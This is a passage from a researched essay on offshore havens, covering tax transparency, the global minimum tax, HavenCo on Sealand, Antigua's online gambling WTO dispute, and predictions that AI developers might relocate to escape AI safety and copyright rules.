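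These promises were easy to make because most covered information only on request. French inspectors usually had to name the taxpayer and explain their suspicion before Switzerland or Jersey would look for an account, and they could not ask about accounts they had never heard of.

After the financial crisis, the OECD and the G20 group of large economies tried again in 2009 with a new list of havens. A haven could leave the list by signing 12 agreements to share information, and some signed with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, where they had few clients. The political scientist Charles Dainoff, whose work Dharmapala reviews, found no sign that the campaigns of 2000 and 2009 reduced foreign direct investment in havens.

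Bank deposits are a better measure of hidden wealth. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) that an agreement between, say, France and Switzerland cut French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 per cent. But account holders mostly moved the money to havens without such an agreement, which was as easy as changing a ship's flag, and did not bring it back to France.

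### Bank reporting and automatic exchange

The United States got much further when it pressured banks instead of their governments. In 2009 UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, admitted helping American clients hide accounts. It paid $780 million and handed over some clients' names. The next year Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires banks around the world to identify their American customers and report their accounts every year.

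A bank that refuses to report loses 30 per cent of many payments it receives from the United States. If it is owed $100 million of interest on American bonds, for example, $30 million goes to the US Treasury. Few international banks could accept that, even those with no office in America. Bank secrecy laws in the havens were supposed to help banks but now exposed them to this loss, so governments including Switzerland's and the Cayman Islands' signed agreements that let the banks report.

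No other country could have made such a threat so effectively on its own. In 2014 the OECD and the G20 agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments automatically send each other account data. When the saver from Lyon opens an account in Geneva, the bank must ask where she is resident for tax. Each year the bank reports her balance and interest to the Swiss tax authority, which passes them on to France whether or not a French inspector suspects her. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including nearly all the well-known havens.

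The United States has not joined the standard. Under FATCA it receives much more information than it sends, so foreigners can still hide money in American accounts, sometimes through Delaware shell companies. Clients can also get around the standard by buying a house or a painting instead of keeping money in a bank, or by buying residence in a low-tax country and giving the bank that address.

Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage measured the standard's first effects in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020). Foreigners' deposits in offshore centres fell by about 11.5 per cent, and the United States seemed to attract some of the money. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated that about a quarter of the money that left havens in response to the standard went into property.

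Deposits probably understate the effect on tax, because a saver can leave the money in Geneva and start declaring it. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen et al., 2020) found that earlier American enforcement led about 60,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $120 billion.

The EU Tax Observatory's report gives the broadest estimate. Households' offshore wealth was worth about a tenth of the world's annual output both in 2013 and about a decade later, but the share that owners hid from their tax authorities fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The estimate of a quarter depends heavily on assumptions about how many people comply, so the true share could be much higher or lower. Dharmapala also concludes that evasion through foreign accounts may have largely ended.

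### The 15 per cent minimum tax

Better information about accounts did little to stop profit shifting, which companies mostly do openly. The OECD agreed on tighter rules in 2015, but multinationals continued to move profit to low-tax jurisdictions, according to OECD research reported in International Tax Review's *MNEs shift profits to low-tax jurisdictions despite BEPS*.

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The scheme, which the OECD calls Pillar Two, took effect in the first countries in 2024. A haven can still tax a company at 2 per cent, but the company then owes a top-up to 15 per cent.

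If the software company is large enough for the tax to apply, the top-up is 13 per cent of $80 million, or $10.4 million. The haven has the first right to collect this, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

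The minimum tax does not need the haven's agreement. If enough other countries apply the rules, the company owes the $10.4 million anyway, and if the haven refuses to collect it, another government will. Moving the subsidiary to another haven does not help the company either. The tax therefore removes much of the advantage that hosts had been asked to give up under the blacklist.

The tax exempts some profit from real activity. Fuest and Neumeier (2022) explain that in the first year a company could exempt profit equal to 8 per cent of the value of its buildings and equipment in a country and 10 per cent of its payroll there. Both rates fall to 5 per cent over ten years. A royalty company with two employees can exempt almost nothing, but a subsidiary with a $1 billion data centre could have exempted $80 million of profit at the starting rate.

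American companies have a much larger exemption. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups to American firms. That June, the G7 agreed to exclude corporate groups with American parent companies from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits firmly enough.

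The wider group of 147 countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. It "largely eliminates" top-up taxes for eligible American groups, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026), but Moore Kingston Smith's *Pillar Two* notes that host countries' domestic top-up taxes still apply to them. An American group with the royalty in the table would therefore still pay $17 million if the haven had such a tax. If the haven had none, no other country could add a top-up under the agreement, and the group would owe only whatever American law added to the $6.6 million. A German group in the same haven could still owe a top-up to another country.

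Other countries may apply for the same treatment, but the United States was the only one on the list when the exemption began. Zorka Milin, who works for a coalition against financial secrecy, told the International Bar Association that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. The United States had similarly weakened the 2001 campaign by refusing to support measures that might limit its own choices. Between these two episodes, it did more than any other country to end bank secrecy, which was costing it revenue.

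### Has profit shifting fallen?

The best early evidence comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, which uses company accounts for 2024 to compare multinationals just above the €750 million threshold for paying the minimum tax with similar ones just below it. Tax rates rose for the groups above the threshold relative to those below it, and OECD (2026) reports no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Because the comparison covers companies near the threshold, it may miss how giants such as Apple or Microsoft responded.

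From these results the OECD estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or $90 billion to $124 billion, according to a news report carried by WDEZ. That is 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of global corporate tax revenue. The OECD had forecast $155 billion to $192 billion a year, or 6.5 to 8.1 per cent, in *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024). The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* argues that the forecast relied on old data, assumed that nearly every country would join and ignored exemptions that any political deal would need. The criticism seems fair, although revenue may grow as more countries apply the rules.

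Companies can pay more tax without moving profit back. The software company would pay $17 million instead of $6.6 million without changing its royalty. But the minimum tax cuts the company's saving on each dollar it shifts, from 23 cents to 10, so the company has less reason to pay lawyers and accountants for the arrangement. In its latest modelling, the OECD predicts that profit shifting will eventually be 22.6 to 44.6 per cent lower than if no country had adopted the current rules. Its 2024 forecast was a larger fall, of about half.

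The evidence of success is much stronger for hidden wealth than for profit shifting. Researchers have observed deposits leaving havens and people declaring their accounts, while the predicted fall in shifted profit comes from a model. The EU Tax Observatory found that multinationals still booked about 35 per cent of their foreign profits in havens in 2022, a share that had hardly changed since the reforms of 2015. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies restructuring in response to the tax and in some cases sidestepping its purpose.

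Several havens are meanwhile earning more than before. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax. Guernsey's treasury chief said that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher rate. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects the 15 per cent rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times (2026).

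Clients may be staying because another haven would no longer save them much, or because they value the lawyers, courts and experience they already have. John Vella, a tax specialist at Oxford, warned in the same Financial Times report that companies will want to see how the rules settle before they decide. Havens can also compete with tax incentives the rules still allow. OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) explains that the January 2026 package made more room for incentives tied to real activity. A host that can no longer gain much from a 2 per cent rate may therefore offer a subsidy for a laboratory or a factory instead.

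## HavenCo on Sealand and online gambling in Antigua, 1990s to 2013

Bank secrecy laws protected financial records. In the 1970s governments began to worry that companies would move other kinds of records abroad too. Several countries had set rules for storing personal information, but the rules covered only databases inside their borders, so some companies shipped computers and storage media to places with looser laws. An association of German detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg.

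The fullest history of the idea of a data haven is *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012). Grimmelmann found the term in a 1976 US government report. In 1978 Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, published a spoof feasibility study for "Project Goldfish", a data store run like a Swiss bank. Norman predicted that small countries would offer such services just as they offered low taxes.

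Governments closed much of this gap by regulating the transfer of data as well as its storage. For instance, the European Union's 1995 data protection directive restricted sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. A company could still find a country willing to store its files, but it might break the law at home by sending them there.

By then the idea of data havens had reached novelists and programmers. In Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988), Grenada, Singapore and Cyprus store personal data that companies want but cannot legally keep. The cypherpunks, a loose group of libertarian programmers who came together in the early 1990s, wanted to use encryption to put people's messages and identities beyond the reach of governments. In 1993 one of them, Timothy May, released BlackNet, a demonstration of an anonymous market for information that governments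 might ban. Officials in the 1970s had feared that data havens could hold files about people without their consent, but the cypherpunks liked them as places where people could publish what they wanted to say.

Several people with these views moved to Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. Vince Cate arrived in 1994 and opened a hosting company. Sean Hastings, a programmer who worked on online gambling, followed in 1997 and started another. In 1998 Hastings met Ryan Lackey, who had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at a cryptography conference on the island. They agreed that Anguilla was unsuitable because gambling and pornography were illegal there, a court could shut a company down, and Hastings was tired of local corruption. They considered Pacific islands and building their own land on an underwater bank about a hundred miles from San Diego. The most promising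 place they found was Sealand, which was described in a book called *How to Start Your Own Country*.

### A platform that no state recognised

Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Its deck measures 120 feet by 50 and stands on two hollow concrete legs. The British government abandoned it in 1948. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran an unlicensed radio station from another old fort. That fort turned out to be inside British waters, and a court fined him £100 for broadcasting from it. He moved to Sealand at the end of 1966, lost the platform for a few months, then retook it in April 1967 and fought off a rival station's crews with petrol bombs. That September he declared it a principality, with himself as prince.

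British officials had already offered to buy Roy Bates out for £5,000, but he asked for £90,000. In 1968 his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy, and prosecutors charged both men with firearms offences. The judge ruled that the firearms law did not apply on the platform because it stood outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles from shore.

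The judge in this case decided only how far one British statute reached, though Sealand's supporters treat the ruling as proof of independence. Parliament could have passed a statute that reached further. Officials drafted a bill to let them retake the platform, then dropped it because Bates was doing no real harm. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles, which took in Sealand.

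No country officially recognises Sealand. A German court ruled in 1978 that a man-made platform is not territory and that Sealand's supposed citizens did not live together as a people. The judges accepted that 30 to 40 people lived on the platform, but Grimmelmann puts the usual number at four or fewer. Foreign courts had to respect the tanker *Saiga*'s papers because a recognised government had issued them, but nobody had to respect Bates's papers, even though he had lived on Sealand for years.

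### What HavenCo promised and what it built

Hastings and Lackey launched HavenCo on Sealand in 2000, with money from several successful internet entrepreneurs. Customers would pay to keep servers on the platform, where they could run a casino or store company records that no foreign court could demand. HavenCo banned spam, hacking and child pornography but otherwise promised to leave customers alone. Lackey said customers "want a different set of laws they can comply with".

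The business plan predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. A stock market listing would ideally value the company at $500 million and leave Lackey, Hastings and his wife Jo with almost $50 million in shares each. The founders told reporters that they would fill the machine rooms with nitrogen, so that an intruder would need breathing equipment, and that four heavily armed guards would always be on duty. Cables to several countries would make it hard for Britain to cut the platform off, and a satellite link would serve as a backup. If attackers got aboard anyway, staff would switch off the customer's server, destroy it if necessary and refund the payment. Investors also heard that, if all else failed, HavenCo would accept British law and become an ordinary British hosting company.

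*Wired* magazine put HavenCo on its cover, and newspapers around the world repeated the company's claims. In 2003 Lackey, who had left by then, told a hackers' conference what the company had really built. There was no nitrogen, and the leg supposedly full of servers had never been full. Staff kept visitors out of it because there was nothing to see. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company that provided service through it later went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Attackers sometimes knocked the network offline for days by flooding it with traffic.

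HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that its prices were about ten times those of comparable hosting on land. Ten customers on the cheapest plan would have paid $90,000 a year in total, and HavenCo would have needed more than 7,000 of them to earn $65 million in a year. It told a reporter in 2002 that it had been profitable since 2001, but it was only covering its day-to-day cash costs while its other debts grew.

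### The quarrel with the Bates family

One of those debts was to Sealand. HavenCo's founders had expected large profits within a few years, so the original agreement committed the company to a series of large cash payments. Michael Bates, who by then was running Sealand for his father, informally let HavenCo defer the payments until the autumn of 2001.

Then a new adviser to the family began to intervene. According to Lackey, the adviser recommended expensive and unreliable changes to the network and wanted customers' enquiries to go through a girlfriend in Britain. The adviser also worried that HavenCo was hurting Sealand's chances of recognition. Lackey began adding services without telling the family, including one that forwarded anonymous email.

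In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed a film-streaming service on Sealand. Tan would buy DVDs legally and let only one customer at a time watch each film. An American court had already found that a similar music service infringed copyright, but Sealand had signed no copyright treaty and could have made the service legal under its own law. The family refused because they feared that the United States would put pressure on Britain, which would then put pressure on them. Lackey complained that HavenCo now faced more restrictions than an American internet provider, and decided to leave.

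That November Sealand agreed to take over the company, restructure its debts and issue the shares that investors and staff had never received. Lackey handed over control of the servers and was to stay on as a reseller. He says that the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept personal computers he had left on the platform and never paid the $220,000 he was owed. When the dispute became public in August 2003, a representative of Sealand said that Lackey had no valid visa to return. Michael Bates disputes Lackey's account and says that he too put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and received almost nothing.

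HavenCo continued under the family's control with much stricter rules. By 2007 its terms banned copyright infringement, libel and any pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. In 2008 its website went offline, and its web address then pointed to a server outside Sealand's network.

### Too little law or too few customers?

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that HavenCo's challenge to governments failed because they control the businesses a data haven depends on, especially banks. Grimmelmann finds this incomplete and argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. HavenCo helped its customers avoid the laws of their own countries, but it needed Sealand to count as a state under international law, so that Britain could not enter. It also needed Sealand's own law to protect its property and its contract with the Bates family.

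After the takeover, Lackey could have complained to a Sealand tribunal, but under Sealand's constitution it could only have advised the prince, who was the other party to the dispute. He could also have sued in Britain, but to win he would have had to persuade a judge that British courts had authority over Sealand, and HavenCo's whole business rested on the claim that they did not. Lackey compared his position to a catch-22.

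HavenCo's founders wrote in their business plan that the family was unlikely to break the contract, because HavenCo's staff would occupy the platform and so control it. This was a weak safeguard against people who had seized the platform by force and held it for more than thirty years. HavenCo depended on the goodwill of one family, whereas tax havens tend to be better governed than other countries, and even Liberia's shipowners could rely on managers in the United States.

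British power played a limited part in HavenCo's failure. Britain never raided the platform or cut its connections, though the family's fear of British pressure stopped Tan's film service. The platform was never independent of Britain in practice. Supplies came by boat from the English coast, and when Sealand caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only person aboard. Sealand's head of security told a reporter in 2001 that the British government would not let a foreign power take it over.

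The poor connections do not explain the failure well either, because a company with plenty of paying customers could probably have bought a second cable. The connections did make a bad service worse, and the bankruptcy that caused the longest outage was bad luck.

HavenCo's biggest problem was that few people needed it. Suppose a company in Chicago keeps its emails on Sealand to avoid handing them over in a lawsuit. A Chicago judge has no power over the platform, but can order the company to retrieve the emails and jail its managers for contempt if they refuse. Moving the data would not protect the company while its managers, offices and bank accounts remained under the court's jurisdiction, and Sealand had no room for them.

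Other possible customers had cheaper choices. Gambling companies that approached HavenCo found that they had to incorporate in a country before they could take payments there, and they then usually rented servers in the same place. People whose opinions were illegal at home could often publish them from the United States. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client HavenCo publicly confirmed, later moved its website to a company in Arkansas. Professional criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards, and people who wanted free music could copy it from each other. Enthusiasts would not pay much either. When The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, asked the public in 2007 to help it buy Sealand, it raised just over $20,000, while an estate agent was advertising the platform for €750 million.

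Some customers may have stayed away because they did not trust the Bates family, in which case weak law partly explains the weak demand. But HavenCo had been open for more than two years, with about ten customers, before the family took it over. The lack of customers may help to explain the takeover. Delaware would lose a large income if it broke its promises to its clients, but HavenCo had paid Sealand so little that the family had almost nothing to lose. Because Sealand had no courts, the investors and creditors had no way to recover their money.

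### Antigua's licensed casinos

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had the international recognition that Sealand lacked. It became independent from Britain in 1981 and was a founding member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. It had an airport, banks, courts and room for offices, so a gambling company could base its whole business there instead of just its servers. In the mid-1990s Antigua began to license online casinos and bookmakers. It later estimated that at least 80 per cent of their revenue came from customers in the United States.

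One of the first was World Sports Exchange, which several young Americans set up in 1996. A customer in New York wired at least $300 to an account in Antigua and placed bets on American sports by telephone or over the internet. The company kept a commission on each bet. In one 15-month period, Americans sent it about $5.3 million.

Its founders argued that the betting took place in Antigua, where the company held the money and a licence. American prosecutors looked instead at where the customer was, and in 1998 they charged the founders under the Wire Act, a 1961 law that bars betting businesses from taking sports bets over telephone lines that cross state or national borders. One of the founders, Jay Cohen, returned to the United States to fight the case. A jury convicted him in 2000, and a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison. His partners stayed in Antigua, where American prosecutors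 could not easily reach them.

A licence from a recognised country protected an operator inside that country but not in the United States, so other executives risked arrest if they travelled there. In July 2006 American police arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of the online bookmaker BetOnSports, while he was changing planes in Texas.

The US government had also collected about $1.2 billion in fines, forfeitures and seizures from people and operators in Antigua by 2015, according to a 2016 Jamaica Observer article written in support of Antigua's position. The same article gives the country's annual output as $1 billion.

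By Antigua's account, online gambling employed about 3,000 people at its peak around 1999 and fewer than 500 by 2003. American prosecutions were probably one cause of the decline, but other jurisdictions were licensing casinos by then, and some of the jobs would have gone to them anyway.

### Blocking the payments

Prosecutors could not arrest people who stayed in Antigua, but the casinos' customers mostly used American banks. In 2002 Citibank agreed with New York's attorney general to refuse credit card payments to online casinos. This was technically simple because card networks give every merchant a code for its type of business, and gambling has its own code. A bank could reject every payment with that code without knowing anything about the casino.

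Congress extended this approach to the whole country in October 2006 with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. The act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept card payments, transfers or cheques for online bets that were illegal under federal or state law. It also required regulators to make banks and payment companies identify and block such payments. The act did not punish gamblers, and enforcing it required no help from the countries that licensed the casinos. Four years later, the United States used banks in much the same way to break bank secrecy.

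The act immediately hurt companies that obeyed it. PartyGaming, an online poker company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, earned most of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost more than half their value on the first trading day after Congress passed the act, and it stopped taking bets from the United States.

Other companies stayed in the American market and disguised their payments. In 2011 American prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest poker sites still serving Americans, and alleged that the sites' payment processors had set up fake online shops that appeared to sell goods such as jewellery and golf balls. Payments got past the block for years, but operators who stayed now risked charges of bank fraud as well as illegal gambling.

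Customers of those sites had little protection. Grimmelmann mentions a cheating scandal at Absolute Poker, which operated from Costa Rica with a licence from a Mohawk commission in Quebec. Its managers denied that anyone had cheated American players until the evidence was almost conclusive. Most of the people who lost money this way lived far from the regulator meant to protect them.

### What Antigua won at the WTO

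Antigua was a WTO member, so it could take the United States to an international tribunal, which no one could do for Sealand. It brought the case in 2003. In the services trade agreement that took effect in 1995, the United States had promised to open its market for recreational services. American officials said they had never meant to include gambling, but the WTO ruled that the promise covered it.

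The United States also argued that it could ban online gambling under the agreement's exception for protecting public morals. The WTO's appeal judges accepted in 2005 that three federal gambling laws, including the Wire Act, served this purpose. But a country that uses the exception must not discriminate against foreigners. An American horse-racing law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets, and the United States had not shown that it let foreign companies do the same. The United States therefore lost, but on a much narrower point than Antigua had hoped for.

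The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and a second panel found that it had not done so. Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate. The arbitrators' decision, published as the WTO's *United States* (2007), explains how it calculated its losses. Antigua started with a consulting firm's estimates of online gambling revenue and proposed three ways to work out what its operators would have earned if the American market had been open:

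| Estimate of Antigua's loss | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Antigua keeps its 2003 share of the world market, 21 per cent | $3.45 billion |
| Revenue stays at its 2001 level until 2006, then grows by 8.7 per cent a year | $2.40 billion |
| Revenue stays at its 2001 level | $1.61 billion |

In each case Antigua subtracted its actual or forecast revenue and multiplied the difference by 1.41, to allow for the further spending that gambling income would have created on the island. It took this multiplier from a figure for tourism in Barbados. It then claimed $3.443 billion a year, almost exactly the highest of the three results.

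The figures behind these sums were weak. The consultants put the revenue of Antigua's operators in 2001 at $2.392 billion, but the United States pointed out that this was more than the consultants' own later estimate for all online gamblers in North America that year. It was also more than twice Antigua's annual output even in the mid-2010s. If the figure was roughly right, most of the money must have gone to foreign owners and winning customers without entering the local economy. The arbitrators agreed that the consultants' explanation of their methods "leaves much to be desired", but gave some weight to the gambling industry's wide use of the data.

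An even larger dispute was over what the United States would have had to do to comply. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its whole online gambling market. The United States replied that it could have complied by opening only betting on horse races, because the ruling against it covered nothing else. *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, a note from the American Society of International Law, reports that two of the three arbitrators sided with the United States. The third dissented, reasoning that Antigua's assumption was fair because American officials accepted that full opening would satisfy the ruling. But the dissenter also noted that Antigua's calculations ignored the competition it would have faced from American casinos in an open market.

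The arbitrators awarded Antigua $21 million a year, 0.6 per cent of what it had claimed. The United States had been prepared to pay $500,000, according to Education International's *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute* (2008).

The award allowed Antigua to retaliate but did not require the United States to pay it. When a country loses a WTO case and does not comply, the winner may usually withdraw trade benefits, for example by taxing the loser's exports. Antigua buys so little from the United States that Americans would barely notice such a tax, while Antiguans would pay more for imports. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round in Online Gambling Fight With U.S* gives the example of selling American software and CDs without copyright protection, up to the value of the award. The WTO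 formally authorised the suspension in January 2013.

Crawford (2014), in *The Online Gambling Conflict*, sees the award as evidence that the WTO can address the concerns of developing countries while respecting the interests of rich ones. The WTO did let a tiny country win a public ruling against the United States, but the ruling did not reopen the American market. The US trade office (USTR) lists the case as pending on its page *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, and the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that hope of a settlement was beginning to fade.

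### Why recognition was not enough

If HavenCo's servers had been in Antigua, Lackey could at least have gone to court when the company's partners took it over. Antigua's recognition as a state gave its clients a real legal system, and is probably why its gambling industry employed thousands of people while HavenCo had about ten customers. But Antigua still could not make American banks send money to its casinos.

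Panama and Liberia never faced this problem, because an American company that hired a Liberian tanker broke no American law. Antigua's licence was meant to permit a sale that American law prohibited. The Navy had a reason to protect the ships' arrangement, but no American agency had a reason to protect Antigua's. American casinos and racetracks competed for the same gamblers, so they had good reason to want the sales stopped.

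The two cases also suggest that a large country can leave a data haven alone until it does enough harm to matter. Britain tolerated Sealand for decades because it did little harm. Antigua's casinos attracted prosecutors within two years because they took millions of dollars from Americans. If HavenCo had reached its target of $65 million a year, payment blocking would probably have been a risk for it too.

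An AI developer that sold subscriptions from a haven would depend on the same card networks and banks. A government that had banned its service could block the payments without the host's consent. If the developer gave its model away, the government would have no payments to block.

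## The prediction of AI havens and the choice of where to train, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, predicted that AI firms would copy offshore finance. His example is a firm that wants to sway an election in a neighbouring country by selling false stories to one of the parties. This is illegal at home, so the firm spreads the work across Bermuda, Ireland and Brazil, buys its training data from a country with weak privacy law and sends the profits to Guernsey.

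Nussbaum expects this to work because AI resembles money. Both cross borders almost instantly and are hard to find or seize abroad, and investigating either requires help from several governments with different laws. He also argues that if shipowners can find lighter rules for ships, which are large and easy to track, software owners should be able to do the same more easily.

Flags of convenience never depended on hiding ships. Governments knew where the ships were and mostly tolerated the arrangement, and port inspectors could still detain dangerous ones. In Nussbaum's example, the neighbouring country could prosecute the party that bought the stories. Secret bank accounts are a closer comparison, because the customer wants secrecy as much as the supplier does.

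Nussbaum did not expect every AI company to behave like this. In 2023 the most effective systems were expensive and mostly belonged to large firms with a lot to lose legally and in reputation. He thought the danger would grow as models became smaller and cheaper and reached organisations with less to lose. His description of the large firms still fits frontier developers in 2026, so his argument applies mainly to other operators.

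### Hopes and fears of a move abroad

A Human Progress article first published in July 2025 favours AI havens, and adds the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador to Singapore and Estonia as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. It assumes that governments serve people better when they compete, as hamburger chains do, and that money and talent go where governments treat them well. American-flagged ships made up half of the world's merchant capacity in the 1950s and make up 0.57 per cent today, and the article suggests that licensing AI in the United States could drive developers away in the same way.

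Estonia, Singapore, the Emirates and El Salvador mostly offer advantages other than lighter AI rules. Estonia does not tax reinvested profits and lets founders set up a company online, but it belongs to the EU, so the AI Act applies there. Singapore offers research grants and good infrastructure, and the Emirates and El Salvador offer very low taxes. A start-up could use any of them much as other companies use tax havens.

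The shipping figures are also weak evidence about licensing. American owners changed flags mainly to save on wages, and the American share in the 1950s was unusually high because the United States had built so many ships during the war. AI developers would probably leave on that scale only if a licence raised their costs about as much as American wages raised shipowners' costs. Human Progress does not estimate what a licence would cost.

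Some people who want much stricter rules make a similar prediction. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building AI that could outsmart humanity (superintelligence), opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. This is partly because American companies could build them in the Emirates or China instead. Companies could also continue at home by using existing data centres more efficiently. For example, the cost of training a model like GPT-2, an early language model, has fallen from about $43,000 to about $73. Leahy and Alfour therefore want an international prohibition that takes effect once enough countries have joined.

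In predicting a move abroad, they assume that developers want to build superintelligence badly enough to relocate, that another country would take them, and that the US government would let them go. The last assumption seems the most doubtful. As evidence that companies might move, they quote The New Yorker's report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once suggested playing world powers against each other, perhaps through a bidding war. But that was a proposal for making money from governments, so it is poor evidence of how a company would respond to a ban.

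Tshilidzi Marwala sees the same danger in safety testing. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, he warns that if one country requires strict tests of advanced models and another does not, developers may move to the second, where avoiding safety rules would give them a competitive advantage. He also notes that large firms can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems, while start-ups often cannot. If so, the firms best able to use a haven are also best able to comply without one. He proposes requiring developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models before they can sell them. Governments could enforce this against a company in a haven without the host country's help.

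All four arguments are based on the incentives developers would face. None includes an example of a frontier developer that moved abroad to escape an AI rule.

### What firms did after threatening to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It stayed, and now has an Irish subsidiary. His first remark may have put some pressure on the negotiators, but the French, German and Italian governments also argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models, so its effect is hard to separate from their influence.

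OpenAI had already withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it, at the end of March 2023, to stop processing Italians' personal data. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form to opt out of having OpenAI train on one's data. A charter in another country would not have exempted OpenAI from the order, because the authority was protecting people in Italy.

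In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. When it released the first of them that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta kept Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp running there, so it gave up only a small part of its European business.

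In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, warning that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because it focused on the largest models. A year later he signed a narrower safety law, and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

OpenAI and Meta threatened to give up European customers. Moving to a haven would not have helped them, because the rules they disliked applied to services for Europeans wherever the company was based. The California letter comes closer to the predictions about havens, because it warned of people moving away. But the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving to another state would not have avoided it. These cases are better evidence of how companies bargain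 over rules than of where they would move.

### Copyright rules for training

Copyright is a better test of whether an AI developer can move whatever ties it to a country's law. To train a model, a developer copies huge numbers of texts, pictures or songs onto its servers. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens usually decides whether the developer needs permission. A developer can therefore come under a different copyright law by renting servers abroad, without moving its charter, staff or customers.

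Japan and Singapore have some of the most permissive copyright laws on AI training. Since 2019 Japan has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis and other uses in which nobody is meant to enjoy the work itself. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for example when someone copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Under official guidance from 2024, the exception also does not cover training a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in the works it learns from.

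Singapore's exception, in force since 2021, is more specific than Japan's. It covers copying for computational data analysis, but the developer must have lawful access to the works, so it cannot bypass a paywall. Contracts cannot override the exception. Singapore has no general test of unreasonable harm, as Japan does, so developers there can probably predict more easily what the law allows. Annelise Riles listed a clear and stable difference between two laws as one of the conditions for regulatory arbitrage.

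EU law also has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but owners can opt out. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded in November 2026 that this exception generally covers AI training. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar's conditions are that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, may not break technical locks, and must respect machine-readable opt-outs, such as a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may copy. British law has no explicit exception for commercial text and data mining, according to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*.

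| Where the copying happens | Commercial training without permission | Can the owner opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually allowed, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access | No |
| European Union | Usually allowed with lawful access | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No explicit exception | Not needed without an exception |

Suppose a photographer in Lyon puts her pictures on a public website with a machine-readable opt-out. A developer that copies them onto a server in Paris to train a model breaks French copyright law. If the developer copies them onto a server in Singapore instead, local law probably allows the copying, even if its head office is in Paris.

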